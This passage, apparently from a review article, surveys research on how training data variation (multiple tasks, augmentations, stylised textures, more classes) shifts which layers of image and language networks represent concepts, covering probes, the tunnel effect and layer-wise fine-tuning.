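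DINOv3, a large image model with 24 blocks, also represented shape more consistently in later blocks. Replacing the nonlinear function in any single block with one that outputs its input raised the shape score or left it unchanged, as the theory predicts.

They ran a similar test on the language model Gemma 4, using 18 pairs of languages as concepts. For English and Spanish, for example, they took 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua", computed the difference in activations within each pair, and scored how parallel these differences were. Removing the nonlinear function from the last of the model's 35 blocks raised the score for all 18 concepts, from an average of 0.207 to 0.242. The average accuracy of probes on new word pairs rose from 94.4 to 95.3 percent, though it fell slightly for French and Spanish. The probes did well despite the low scores partly because each trained on 40 word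 pairs, so it could average over many slightly different directions.

The Gemma test covered only the last block, so it gives no evidence about the change from layer to layer. The image tests show a steady rise, but in each comparison the researchers changed the network and kept the training data the same. They have not tested whether different training data changes the layers' scores as the law predicts.

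### Training on many tasks

The targets a network learns can determine whether it represents a concept consistently at all. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, generated data from five underlying quantities, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry. They scrambled these quantities into a much higher-dimensional input. A classifier trained on this input with half of the possible values did badly on the other half. They then trained networks on different numbers of yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the examples according to a weighted sum of the five quantities.

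When the network was trained on one task, the layer before the output kept little except the answer. With eight tasks, a classifier trained on that layer using half of the range was more than 90 percent accurate on the other half. With nine tasks, a stricter test showed that the layer also represented the sizes of the quantities consistently, although the network had been trained only on which side of a line each example was on.

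Johnston and Fusi explain this by noting that the answers to a hundred such tasks still depend on only five quantities, so one five-dimensional representation can serve them all. When they replaced these tasks with ones that assigned regions of the data to "yes" or "no" at random, the answers had no shared structure and the networks did not recover the five quantities. Networks trained on 15 of the original tasks still had strongly consistent representations when the researchers added 45 random tasks.

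The inputs varied in the same way throughout and only the tasks changed, so the results are good evidence about whether a network forms a clean representation at all. They support the view that variation has to be relevant to the task before a network will represent it cleanly. If the tasks use only three of the five quantities, Johnston and Fusi expect the network to represent those three consistently but not the other two, even though its activations would still contain information about all five.

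They don't predict a particular layer. They focused on the layer before the output but also found consistent representations in earlier layers, and changing the network's depth had only a minor effect.

The later proof by Wang and colleagues is also about existence. It covers networks with one hidden layer, a separate output for each concept and a penalty on large weights. In these networks, every optimal solution has a perfect abstraction score as long as the inputs contain no interaction stronger than the concepts themselves. Yang and colleagues found the same condition for ReLU. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues describe a solution in which every hidden layer has a perfect score, so the layers do not differ in how abstractly they represent the concepts.

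Their proof also shows that a network can score perfectly without having features that a person can read. With ReLU, each active unit in the best solution responds to one value of one concept, so a person could name it. With an S-shaped function such as tanh, the units generally respond to mixtures of concepts. The data and the score are the same in both cases, so whether the features are readable depends partly on the activation function.

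### Separating what varies from what stays fixed

Data augmentation lets researchers control nuisance variation directly, and in some cases they can prove what a network will ignore. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) divide the properties behind an image into content *c*, which augmentation never changes, and style *s*, which it may change. If augmentation altered only the wallpaper in the photographs of flats, the wallpaper would be style and everything else would be content.

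The network *g* receives no labels. It sees pairs of images, *x* and *x*′, with the same content but possibly different style, and training minimises

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the outputs for the two images. The second, *H*, is entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread over the available range.

1. To make the first term zero, the output must be the same for both images, so it can't depend on anything that changes between them.
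2. To make the entropy as large as possible, the output must use everything that remains, because discarding some of the content would leave it less spread out.

At the minimum, the output therefore contains all the content and nothing else, though perhaps rearranged. The theorem requires that different properties always produce different images, that every style property has some chance of changing, and that the output has exactly as many dimensions as the content. It also assumes unlimited data.

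If style depends on content, as when a certain kind of flat usually has a certain wallpaper, the output retains some information about style. In tests on artificial data, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the content almost perfectly in every setting. The output explained 7 percent of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80 percent when it depended on content.

Real augmentations fit the theorem less well. Crops and colour changes don't change what an object is, but in rendered images of objects, neither alone preserved the object's class well, while the two combined did.

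Like the multi-task results, this theorem predicts which information the output will contain, but not what the layers before it will contain. A network could discard information about the wallpaper in its first layer or its last and still satisfy the theorem.

The variation here is nuisance variation, so training removes the varied property from the output instead of producing a clean feature for it.

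### When a network learns each concept

How much a concept changes the data affects how soon a network learns it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models to generate pictures of circles from a description of their colour and size. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles. The test was to generate a small blue circle, which requires handling colour and size separately.

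Park and colleagues define a concept's signal as how much the image changes when the concept changes. They strengthened the colour signal by increasing the contrast between red and blue, and the size signal by increasing the difference between the large and small circles. In both cases, the model learned the concept in fewer training steps when the signal was stronger. Before the model learned to combine the concepts, it responded to the request for a small blue circle with something closer to one of the training classes. The relative strength of the two signals determined which class.

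The linear theory of Yang and colleagues gives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. The time the shape signal takes to reach a given strength is inversely proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and in the targets, so doubling either one halves the time.

Their theory also predicts that the abstraction score can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. With very small initial weights, the score comes close to 1 and can stay there long enough to look permanent. In their small image networks, the highest score during training was indeed lower when the initial weights were larger. The measured score can therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the data.

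When a concept appears during training also depends on the test. When Park and colleagues adjusted the model's activations directly, it could generate small blue circles after about 6,000 training steps. With ordinary descriptions as prompts, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others failed throughout. In another experiment, with red and blue shapes, leaving the word "red" out of some descriptions of red triangles slowed learning. When they always left it out, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones.

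These results predict when a network learns a concept, and Park and colleagues did not compare layers. The strength of a concept's signal also depends on how much of the image changes, so a strong signal does not correspond to a particular level of abstraction. In the photographs of flats, new wallpaper would have a far stronger signal than a chair moved into the doorway, although only the chair changes the answer.

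## What do augmented images change in each layer?

When researchers add altered copies of images to a training set, the network usually becomes more invariant to those alterations, and its late layers remain the most invariant. Training on images with replaced textures also mainly affected the late layers. The clearest case of a concept shifting between layers comes from self-supervised learning, where the choice of image pairs determined whether object class was most readable in the last layer or a few layers earlier. Researchers have also repaired networks by retraining early layers after a change to pixels and late layers after a change to labels. This links the level of a change to the layer that needs retraining, but the original training data may not have created that link.

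### Augmentations in order of level

Common augmentations can be ranked by the level of the property they alter:

1. Noise, blur and colour shifts alter pixels but leave objects where they are.
2. Cropping, rotation and rescaling alter the position, angle and size of objects.
3. Texture replacement gives a cat the surface of an oil painting but keeps its outline.
4. Swapping the background or an object alters the contents of the scene.

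Augmentations such as added noise and swapped backgrounds are nuisance variation as long as the label stays correct. If each augmentation mainly changes the layers that work at its own level, noise should mainly change the early layers and swapped backgrounds the late ones. Alternatively, invariance to all augmentations may build up towards the output, whatever their level.

The ranking is only approximate, because changing one level can affect how useful another is. For example, a tight crop of a dog changes the framing but also removes most of the dog's outline and leaves its fur. Evidence about the fourth level is indirect, since none of the experiments below trained networks on swapped backgrounds and then compared their layers.

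### Which layers reveal an alteration

Yan and Huang (2020), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, tested where a network keeps information about how an image was altered. They made two versions of a photograph, for example with different amounts of zoom, and passed both through a pretrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers. A linear model then predicted from the activations which version had more zoom, so guessing would be right half the time. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. The table shows the linear model's accuracy on new photographs, with the best block for each alteration in bold.

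| Block of ResNet-18 | Hue (%) | Zoom (%) | Aspect ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **77.5** | 92.2 | 78.7 |
| 2 | 76.6 | **92.8** | 86.3 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 89.1 | **88.8** |
| 4 | 72.5 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 79.1 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 82.9 | 62.8 |

Probe accuracy peaks earliest for hue, the lowest-level property, and falls towards the output for all three. Both predictions therefore have some support, because the peaks roughly follow the level of the alteration and the late blocks are the least informative about all three. But the differences between neighbouring blocks are small, and part of the fall for hue may come from the probe overfitting. Its accuracy on the photographs used to fit it rose from 75 percent in block 1 to 82 percent in block 6, while its accuracy on new ones fell. Later blocks have more channels, which makes it easier for a probe to fit chance patterns.

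Yan and Huang's results show where a trained network is sensitive to zoom or hue, but they did not compare networks trained with and without each augmentation, so any network that classifies photographs might have the same pattern. They also trained one network to rank aspect ratios before training it to classify images, but this gave no improvement over starting from scratch. They took this as a sign that a classifier benefits from discarding such information.

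Current image models retain some very low-level information. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between two images' representations depends partly on how the files were compressed and which camera took them, even though people use these representations to search for images by content.

### Training with and without rotated images

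A direct test needs two networks that differ only in augmentation. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, trained pairs of ResNets on small photographs of 100 kinds of object. One network in each pair also saw copies that were slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled. Lin and colleagues then compared each layer's activations for an image *x* and its altered copy *T*(*x*), using two scores between 0 and 1. Equivariance is high when a linear map *M* turns one set of activations into the other, so that

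*f*(*T*(*x*)) ≈ *M f*(*x*).

The information then remains, though perhaps arranged differently. Invariance is high only when *M* is close to the identity, meaning the activations barely change.

In ResNet-18, invariance rose with depth whether or not the network had trained on augmented images. Augmentation increased invariance in every layer, from 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest. It also increased equivariance in the deeper layers, from 0.45 to about 0.62, so the network had not become more invariant simply by losing information about position. ResNets with 50 and 101 layers gave similar results. As with the robot arms trained in randomised scenes, variation changed how invariant the layers were, but the most invariant layer was still at the end of the network.

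However, invariance doesn't build up towards the output in every network, because in some tasks the answer should shift with the image. Lin and colleagues also trained networks to label each pixel of a photograph, which requires exact positions. Augmentation doubled invariance at the narrowest point of the network, from 0.09 to 0.18, but invariance stayed low in the layers after it, which reconstruct the full-sized image.

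Most current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. In one trained on ImageNet, Lin and colleagues measured invariance of only 0.03 to 0.06 at every depth. They did not train a second transformer without augmentation, so this result shows a difference between network designs but does not show an effect of the training data.

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained two-block transformers on sets of points in space instead of images. They gave the networks 16 altered copies of each object and looked for the computation that made them ignore the alteration. In a network trained on shifted objects, the first block concentrated its attention on a single landmark point and produced an output that opposed the original coordinates. Subtracting the landmark's position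 from every point removes a shift, because the shift moves the landmark and all the other points by the same amount. In a network trained on rescaled objects, they found signs of how it ignored size in the second block, where the attention output was much larger than the running total it was added to and so masked what remained of the object's original size.

Shifting and rescaling are at the same level of abstraction, so level can't explain why the signs appeared in different blocks. A more likely reason is the computation that each invariance requires. This result is suggestive but doesn't establish a general rule, because it covers only two blocks and no intervention confirmed that the networks depended on these mechanisms.

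### The layers that self-supervised training discards

One form of self-supervised learning trains a network without labels on positive pairs, each made of two altered copies of the same photograph. The content-and-style theorem describes what the network's output should retain after this training, but not which layers discard the rest.

In practice, researchers add a few layers called a projector to the end of the network during training and remove them afterwards. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, measured what information the projector removes. When the augmentations included quarter-turn rotations, a small classifier could identify the rotation 67.6 percent of the time from the layer before the projector, but only 25.6 percent of the time from the projector's output, where chance is 25 percent. A classifier could tell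 colour images from greyscale ones 99.3 percent of the time before the projector and 97.4 percent after it, where chance is 80 percent. So the projector removed nearly all the recoverable information about rotation but little of the information about colour.

Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, measured how much this invariance reduces classification accuracy. They attached a three-layer projector to ResNet-50 and trained linear probes at several depths to predict ImageNet classes. For self-supervised networks, accuracy differed by as much as 30 percentage points between the projector and the layer before it. In a vision transformer, the differences between layers reached 20 points, and for SimCLR the projector's first layer was best. When networks of the same designs were trained with labels, the last layer was best. In one self-supervised network,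 the gap was small at the start of training and widened after 10 passes through the data.

Bordes and colleagues then changed what counted as a positive pair. When they paired photographs that an already trained network represented similarly, the advantage of removing the projector shrank considerably on several tasks. The advantage reversed on ImageNet when they paired any two photographs of the same class, and probes did much better on the projector's last layer than on the layer before the projector.

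This is the closest that experiments on images have come to testing the location claim. All the networks represent object class, and probes measured it at more than one depth. The pairs vary at different levels. Two crops of one dog differ in framing and colour, while photographs of two dogs also differ in pose, background and the animal itself. The layer where class was most readable changed, but only within the end of the network. Same-class pairs also bring labels into training, so the network had to represent class. Pairing similar photographs avoids labels, but the effect was weaker.

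Images that another network generated from the activations help explain the change. With ordinary pairs, dogs generated from the last projector layers no longer matched the original's breed. With same-class pairs, the generated dogs matched the breed in every layer. The peak seems to have moved because the last layers stopped discarding class information, not because the network began to compute class in a new place.

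Bordes and colleagues also used rendered objects to compare properties within a single SimCLR network. The lamp's hue was easiest to predict from the third block and the object's rotation from the fourth, so the lower-level property again came earlier. Because the scenes varied in both, this comparison can't show how less varied training would have affected the order.

Results from more recent models also suggest that late layers specialise in the training task. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) describes DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, as already strongly invariant to crops and moderate geometric changes, which are central to its training. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), a model trained to match images to text had its best general-purpose representations in intermediate layers. Matching images to text, like training with image pairs, can therefore make the last layers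 less useful for other tasks.

### Replacing the texture of every training image

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, altered a higher-level property. They created a dataset called Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Fur no longer indicated a cat, but the cat's outline usually remained.

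One experiment tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22 percent after training on ordinary photographs and 81 percent after training on stylised ones, compared with about 96 percent for people.

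Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, achieved much of this change with simpler augmentations. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised their ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 percent to 36.1 percent. Preventing tight crops raised it to 48.7 percent, and applying the augmentations more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2 percent. Variation in pixels made the network rely more on shape, a higher-level property, presumably because the noise and colour distortion made texture less reliable. This fits neither prediction neatly, since both assume that an augmentation affects only how a network treats the property it alters.

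Shape bias describes the output, so neither result shows which layers changed. Hermann and colleagues trained probes on separate layers, but only in networks trained without the added colour distortion, blur and noise. In an AlexNet that usually classified images by texture, probes on the convolutional layers identified shape with 77.9 percent accuracy and texture with 65.6 percent. Accuracy for shape then fell in the layers that produce the classification. A network can therefore classify by texture even when its earlier layers contain plenty of information about shape.

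In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) changed the training images and compared the layers. They showed ResNet-50 pairs of images with the same content but different textures, and other pairs with the same texture but different content. A unit counts towards shape if its activations are strongly correlated across the first kind of pair, and towards texture if they are strongly correlated across the second. From these correlations they estimated the share of units in each stage that encode shape or texture.

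| Stage of ResNet-50 | Shape, ordinary training (%) | Shape, stylised training (%) | Texture, ordinary training (%) | Texture, stylised training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | **42.2** | **42.2** |
| 2 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| 5 | **17.0** | **26.2** | 33.8 | 23.3 |

Replacing the textures had almost no effect on the first three stages and a large effect on the fifth. Texture remained most common in stage 1 and shape in stage 5, so the variation changed how much of each property the late stages encoded, but not where each was most common. This counts against the location claim for shape and texture, at least when measured by share of units. The lack of change in stage 1 is limited evidence, because that stage has only 64 channels and the estimate can't move by less than 1.6 points. Stage 3 provides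 better evidence because it has 512 channels and also barely changed.

The measure counts as shape whatever stylisation leaves intact, including an object's position and small local contours. This matters because *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the earlier account of which cues these networks use. The study suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, instead of setting them against each other, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training methods and vision transformers reduced this reliance.

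Islam and colleagues also trained a small module to draw an object's outline from the activations of the last stage. On ordinary photographs, the outlines were slightly worse for the network trained on stylised images (an overlap score of 76.4 out of 100) than for the one trained on ordinary images (79.8), even though the stylised network had more units for shape. It was clearly better only on stylised photographs.

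In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) found the same general order in vision transformers as in convolutional networks. Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and units in later layers to objects and animals. They analysed already trained models, so their results support this order but don't show how training on stylised images would affect a transformer's layers.

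### Retraining one block at a time

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the link between level and layer through retraining. They trained a network on one dataset, then retrained one block of layers on a small amount of data that differed in a known way, keeping the other layers fixed. They compared the result with retraining every layer.

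| What changed | Dataset | Best part to retrain | Accuracy with that part (%) | Accuracy with all layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels: noise, blur and similar damage | CIFAR-C | first block | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| Kinds of object within each class | Entity-30 | middle block | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Labels reassigned to other classes | CIFAR-Flip | last layer | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Link between bird type and background | Waterbirds | last layer | 89.9 | 88.0 |

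In Entity-30, for instance, the class "vegetables" contains different vegetables in the two datasets. Waterbirds most closely resembles swapped backgrounds. Its original training images mostly show water birds on water and land birds on land, while the new set has equal numbers of every combination. Retraining the last layer probably worked best because the network could already represent birds and only had to stop using the background to classify them.

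Lee and colleagues explain the two extremes with a small network whose output is *v*ᵀφ(*Bx*), where *B* is the first layer, φ is ReLU and *v* is the last layer. Suppose damage turns every input *x* into *Ax*, where *A* is invertible. Replacing *B* with *BA*⁻¹ undoes the damage without changing the last layer, because *BA*⁻¹*Ax* = *Bx*. If the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by *t*, multiplying *v* by *t* is enough. Changing only the first layer may not be enough. If *t* is negative and all the weights in *v* are positive, no choice of *B* can produce the negative outputs required.

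The pattern also appeared in a vision transformer. For tissue images from hospitals with different lighting, retraining only the first step, which encodes the patches, gave 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 92.3 percent for retraining the whole network. For satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three blocks was best, at 44.9 percent compared with 38.9 percent for the whole network. This second result fits the pattern less closely, because Lee and colleagues regard the satellite images as a feature-level change, which would be expected to favor the middle of the network.

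These results support a link between level and layer, since retraining layers near the input works best for low-level changes. They don't show that variation in the original training data created the link. Within each row of the table, every network had trained on the same original data, and Lee and colleagues did not vary that data to see whether the best part to retrain changed. The argument about *A* and *B* holds for any two-layer network of this kind, whatever its training data, because only the first layer receives the pixels.

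The best part to retrain isn't always where the problem is, either. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of a single block, retraining that block restored accuracy to about 92 percent. But after they damaged the last layer, retraining the preceding block worked just as well.

Testing the role of the original training data would require training one network on clean images and another on images with varied damage, then finding the best block to retrain in each. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) separately varies appearance, clutter, objects and the wording of instructions for models that control robots. These categories would suit such a test, but the study varies them only when adapting an already trained model, so it does not test the role of the original data either.

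### Test images can move the peak too

The best layer for a probe can depend on the test images, even when the network is fixed. Bordes and colleagues fitted probes to a ResNet-50 trained with labels, using clean photographs. The last layer was best on clean photographs, but on damaged ones the error was lowest two layers earlier, at 58.0 compared with 59.0 for the last layer. Removing the whole projector raised the error to 63.3.

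*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports a similar effect in a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet. The last layer did well on flowers and everyday objects, but intermediate layers became more useful as the images differed more from the training data, for example through altered contrast or speckle noise. A comparison of two training sets therefore has to use the same test images, because otherwise a shift in the peak may come from the test images rather than the training data.

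Fine-tuning the transformer removed the advantage of the intermediate layers, and accuracy then rose steadily towards the end of the network. Further training had moved the peak, even though the architecture and the kind of image tested were the same. But fine-tuning changes both the training images and the task, so this result can't separate the effect of variation in the images from the effect of the task.

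## Does a broader image collection move the most readable layer?

When researchers trained image networks on more classes, or on cropped and flipped copies of the images, the layer where unfamiliar kinds of object were most readable sometimes moved closer to the output, in some cases by several layers. Variation at quite different levels of abstraction had this effect, and so did making the network shrink the image more slowly. The results link the amount of variation to the most readable layer, but they don't show that each level of variation has its own layer, as the location claim requires.

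### Object detectors in networks that classify scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks with the same AlexNet design. One had learned to name objects in 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes. The other had learned to name scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, in 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection, with 205 classes. None of the Places labels named an object.

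Online workers looked at the image regions that most strongly activated each unit, named what the regions had in common, and sorted the name into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines up to whole scenes. In both networks, units responded mostly to colours and lines near the input and more to objects and scenes near the output. The scene network had more object detectors, even though its labels included no objects. The object network had more detectors for parts such as heads and legs, and these were most common around the fourth of its five convolutional layers.

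The training set therefore changed how many detectors of each kind formed, but not the order of levels. The early layers also responded similarly to the two collections. For each layer, Zhou and colleagues picked the 100 photographs that activated it most from a mixed set of about 200,000. At the second pooling step, ImageNet photographs made up 55 percent of the selection for the object network and 47 percent for the scene network. Just before the output, these shares were 78 and 24 percent. The difference between the networks became clear from the fourth convolutional layer onwards.

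ImageNet varies more at the level of objects, measured by number of labels, yet the network trained on it had fewer object detectors than the scene network. Task relevance explains this better than variety. In the scene network, the number of units devoted to an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. Detecting a bed helps the scene network reach the label "bedroom", while in the ImageNet network the object is itself the label. Since the labels changed along with the photographs, the comparison can't separate the effect of varied images from the effect of the task.

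The networks' design also limited which layers could detect objects. The patch of the image that a unit responded to grew with depth at nearly the same rate in both networks. It averaged about 60 pixels across in the fourth convolutional layer and just over 70 after the fifth.

### Counting detectors layer by layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the online workers with an automatic score.

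1. Take a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark exact pixels.
2. For each unit, mark the places where its activation is in its own top 0.5 percent.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the unit and the concept share by the area that either of them covers.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04, and count the different concepts that a layer's units detect.

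If a unit's marked area covers 100 pixels, a lamp covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, but the networks ranked in the same order at other cutoffs.

This method's results matched the human descriptions. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet after either kind of training, more objects and parts appeared in the fifth, and training on scenes produced more high-level detectors.

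*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, gives unit counts for the scene network based on human descriptions. The table shows the number of units of each kind and their share of the layer, with the highest share in bold.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
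| 1 | 96 | 36 (**38%**) | 19 (20%) | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2 | 256 | 45 (18%) | 53 (**21%**) | 0 | 22 (9%) |
| 3 | 384 | 44 (11%) | 64 (17%) | 13 (3%) | 109 (28%) |
| 4 | 384 | 19 (5%) | 72 (19%) | 17 (4%) | 127 (33%) |
| 5 | 256 | 12 (5%) | 23 (9%) | 16 (**6%**) | 114 (**45%**) |

For every kind of concept, the layer where detectors peak depends on whether one measures their share of the layer's units or their count. Object detectors have their highest share in layer 5 but their highest count in layer 4, which has 50% more units. To show that new training data had moved object detectors by one layer, one would have to rule out that the shift came from the choice of measure.

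The longer study also took a network trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. Of the 256 units in its fifth layer, 139 kept their concept. Others changed, including some that went from detecting dogs to detecting waterfalls, horses or cows. The analysis followed only the fifth layer, so it can't show whether any concept moved to another layer.

A count of detectors can also give a different result from a probe. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the fifth layer's activations, so each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, even though the rotation removed no information and a linear probe could reverse it.

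Later layers do use the detectors. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained on 365 classes of scene. They switched off the 20 units, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. That layer had detectors for more kinds of object than any other layer. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, however, the layer with the most object and part detectors was in the middle, because the remaining layers have to turn objects into pixels.

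### The tunnel effect

Probes can test the effect of breadth in a different way, by measuring how well each layer's activations distinguish kinds of object that the network never trained on. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that deep image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, produce activations that a linear probe can separate into the training classes. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, compress those activations and add little accuracy. By their definition, the tunnel starts at the first layer where a probe reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy.

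In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tunnel began at layer 7. Inside it, the number of directions in which the activations varied appreciably fell to about ten, one for each class. That is enough to distinguish a cat from a lorry, but the network can lose details the task doesn't need, such as those that distinguish two kinds of flower.

To test this, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from another dataset, CIFAR-100. In most cases, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell inside it. Accuracy can therefore peak in a late layer for classes the network was trained on and much earlier for other classes.

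The number of training classes affected where the tunnel began. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but the tunnel began later with 100 classes than with 10, at layer 9 instead of layer 7 in VGG-19 and at layer 31 instead of layer 21 in ResNet-34. The number of images mattered less. In VGG-19, the tunnel also began at layer 7 on CINIC-10, which has ten classes and several times as many images as CIFAR-10. In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and always probed for the CIFAR-10 classes. With more training classes, probe accuracy began to fall at a later layer.

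In plain fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at the fourth layer regardless of depth, so adding layers only made it longer. If researchers report the peak as a fraction of depth, it will appear to move towards the input as they add layers, even if the data stay the same.

### Probing 64 networks at every layer

These experiments used images only 32 pixels wide and little variety in network design. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the tunnel is. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using shallower and deeper versions of VGG, ResNet and the vision transformer. At each layer, they averaged the activations over regions of the image, then fitted one linear probe to the training classes and a separate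 probe to the classes of each of eight other datasets, which included bird species, aircraft models and pet breeds.

This took 8,604 probes. The main summary is the percentage of out-of-distribution performance retained,

*r* = 100 × *a*ₚ / *a*ₘ,

where *a*ₘ is the probe's accuracy at its best layer and *a*ₚ its accuracy at the last layer before the output. If a probe for birds scores 60 percent at layer 9 and 45 percent at the end, *r* is 75. A value of 100 means that there is no tunnel.

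Harun and colleagues place the start of the tunnel at the layer where accuracy on the other datasets peaks, which can differ widely from where Masarczyk and colleagues' definition places it. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32-pixel images, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from layer 9 onwards, but accuracy on the training classes reached 95 percent of its final value only at layer 14. Someone who chose a layer by its accuracy on the training classes would have missed the out-of-distribution decline that began five layers earlier.

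Tunnels were common but not universal. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained an average of less than 80 percent of their best performance across the eight datasets, and 4 retained at least 95 percent.

### Classes, crops and the size of the image

To separate variety from quantity, Harun and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 images and divided it among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with the number of classes fixed at 100, had a relatively small effect. In a statistical model of all the experiments, which accounted for 62 percent of the variation in *r*, the number of classes was the most influential factor and augmentation was second. Whether the network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least.

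The table shows average results from paired comparisons.

| Change | Performance retained before (%) | Performance retained after (%) | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3 | 78.4 | medium |
| Removing the first two shrinking steps from VGG | 64.9 | 84.4 | large |
| Going from 11 to 17 layers in VGG | 89.2 | 69.4 | large |
| Replacing a 17-layer VGG with ResNet-18, which has wider first filters | 76.7 | 66.7 | small |

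These percentages don't show where the peak is. In the bird example, raising accuracy at the end from 45 to 54 percent raises *r* from 75 to 90, but the best layer is still layer 9. The evidence on location comes from individual networks. In ResNet-34, augmentation moved the best layer for unfamiliar classes from layer 14 to layer 22, and in another network from block 11 to block 15. Some designs trained for fewer passes through the data with augmentation than without, which might itself have weakened compression, but ResNet-34 trained for 100 passes in both cases.

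Of the image results, this one supports the location claim most directly. The design and the probed concepts stayed the same, the training data changed, and the peak moved by eight layers. In the self-supervised networks of the previous section, changing the image pairs moved the peak only among the last few layers.

But the most readable layer moved in the same direction whichever level varied. The probes tested for object categories, which stayed readable into later layers with both kinds of variation. Crops and flips vary the framing, a lower level than objects, without changing the label, while additional classes vary both the objects and the label. If each level of variation had its own layer, one would expect varying the framing to affect the peak differently from varying the objects, but nobody has yet compared equal amounts of the two.

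In their revised tunnel hypothesis, Harun and colleagues propose that the number of layers in the extractor is "proportional to the diversity of training inputs", up to the full depth of the network. They treat diversity as a single quantity. Their evidence doesn't establish proportionality, because testing that would require measuring diversity on a scale and plotting the peak layer against it.

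Resolution is harder to interpret. In the 17-layer VGG, increasing the resolution of the same photographs from 32 to 224 pixels moved the start of the tunnel from layer 9 to layer 13. Across all designs, this change had a small effect on *r*, and going only from 32 to 64 pixels had a negligible one. The shift may reflect more low-level variation, since sharper images can differ in more fine detail. It may also occur because a unit that covers 32 pixels spans the full width of the small image but only a seventh of the large one, so the network needs more layers before any unit can cover an object.

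The second row of the table supports this explanation. On 32-pixel images, an 11-layer VGG had a tunnel from layer 7 to layer 10. The tunnel disappeared when Harun and colleagues kept the training images the same but removed the shrinking steps from the network's first two stages, so that each unit covered less of the image. As in the CoinRun agent, how much of the image a unit covers seems to affect where objects are readable, regardless of what varies in the data.

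A later peak also doesn't show that the network computes the concept in a new place. The late layers may discard less information, as in the self-supervised networks, and a rise in *r* mainly reflects that.

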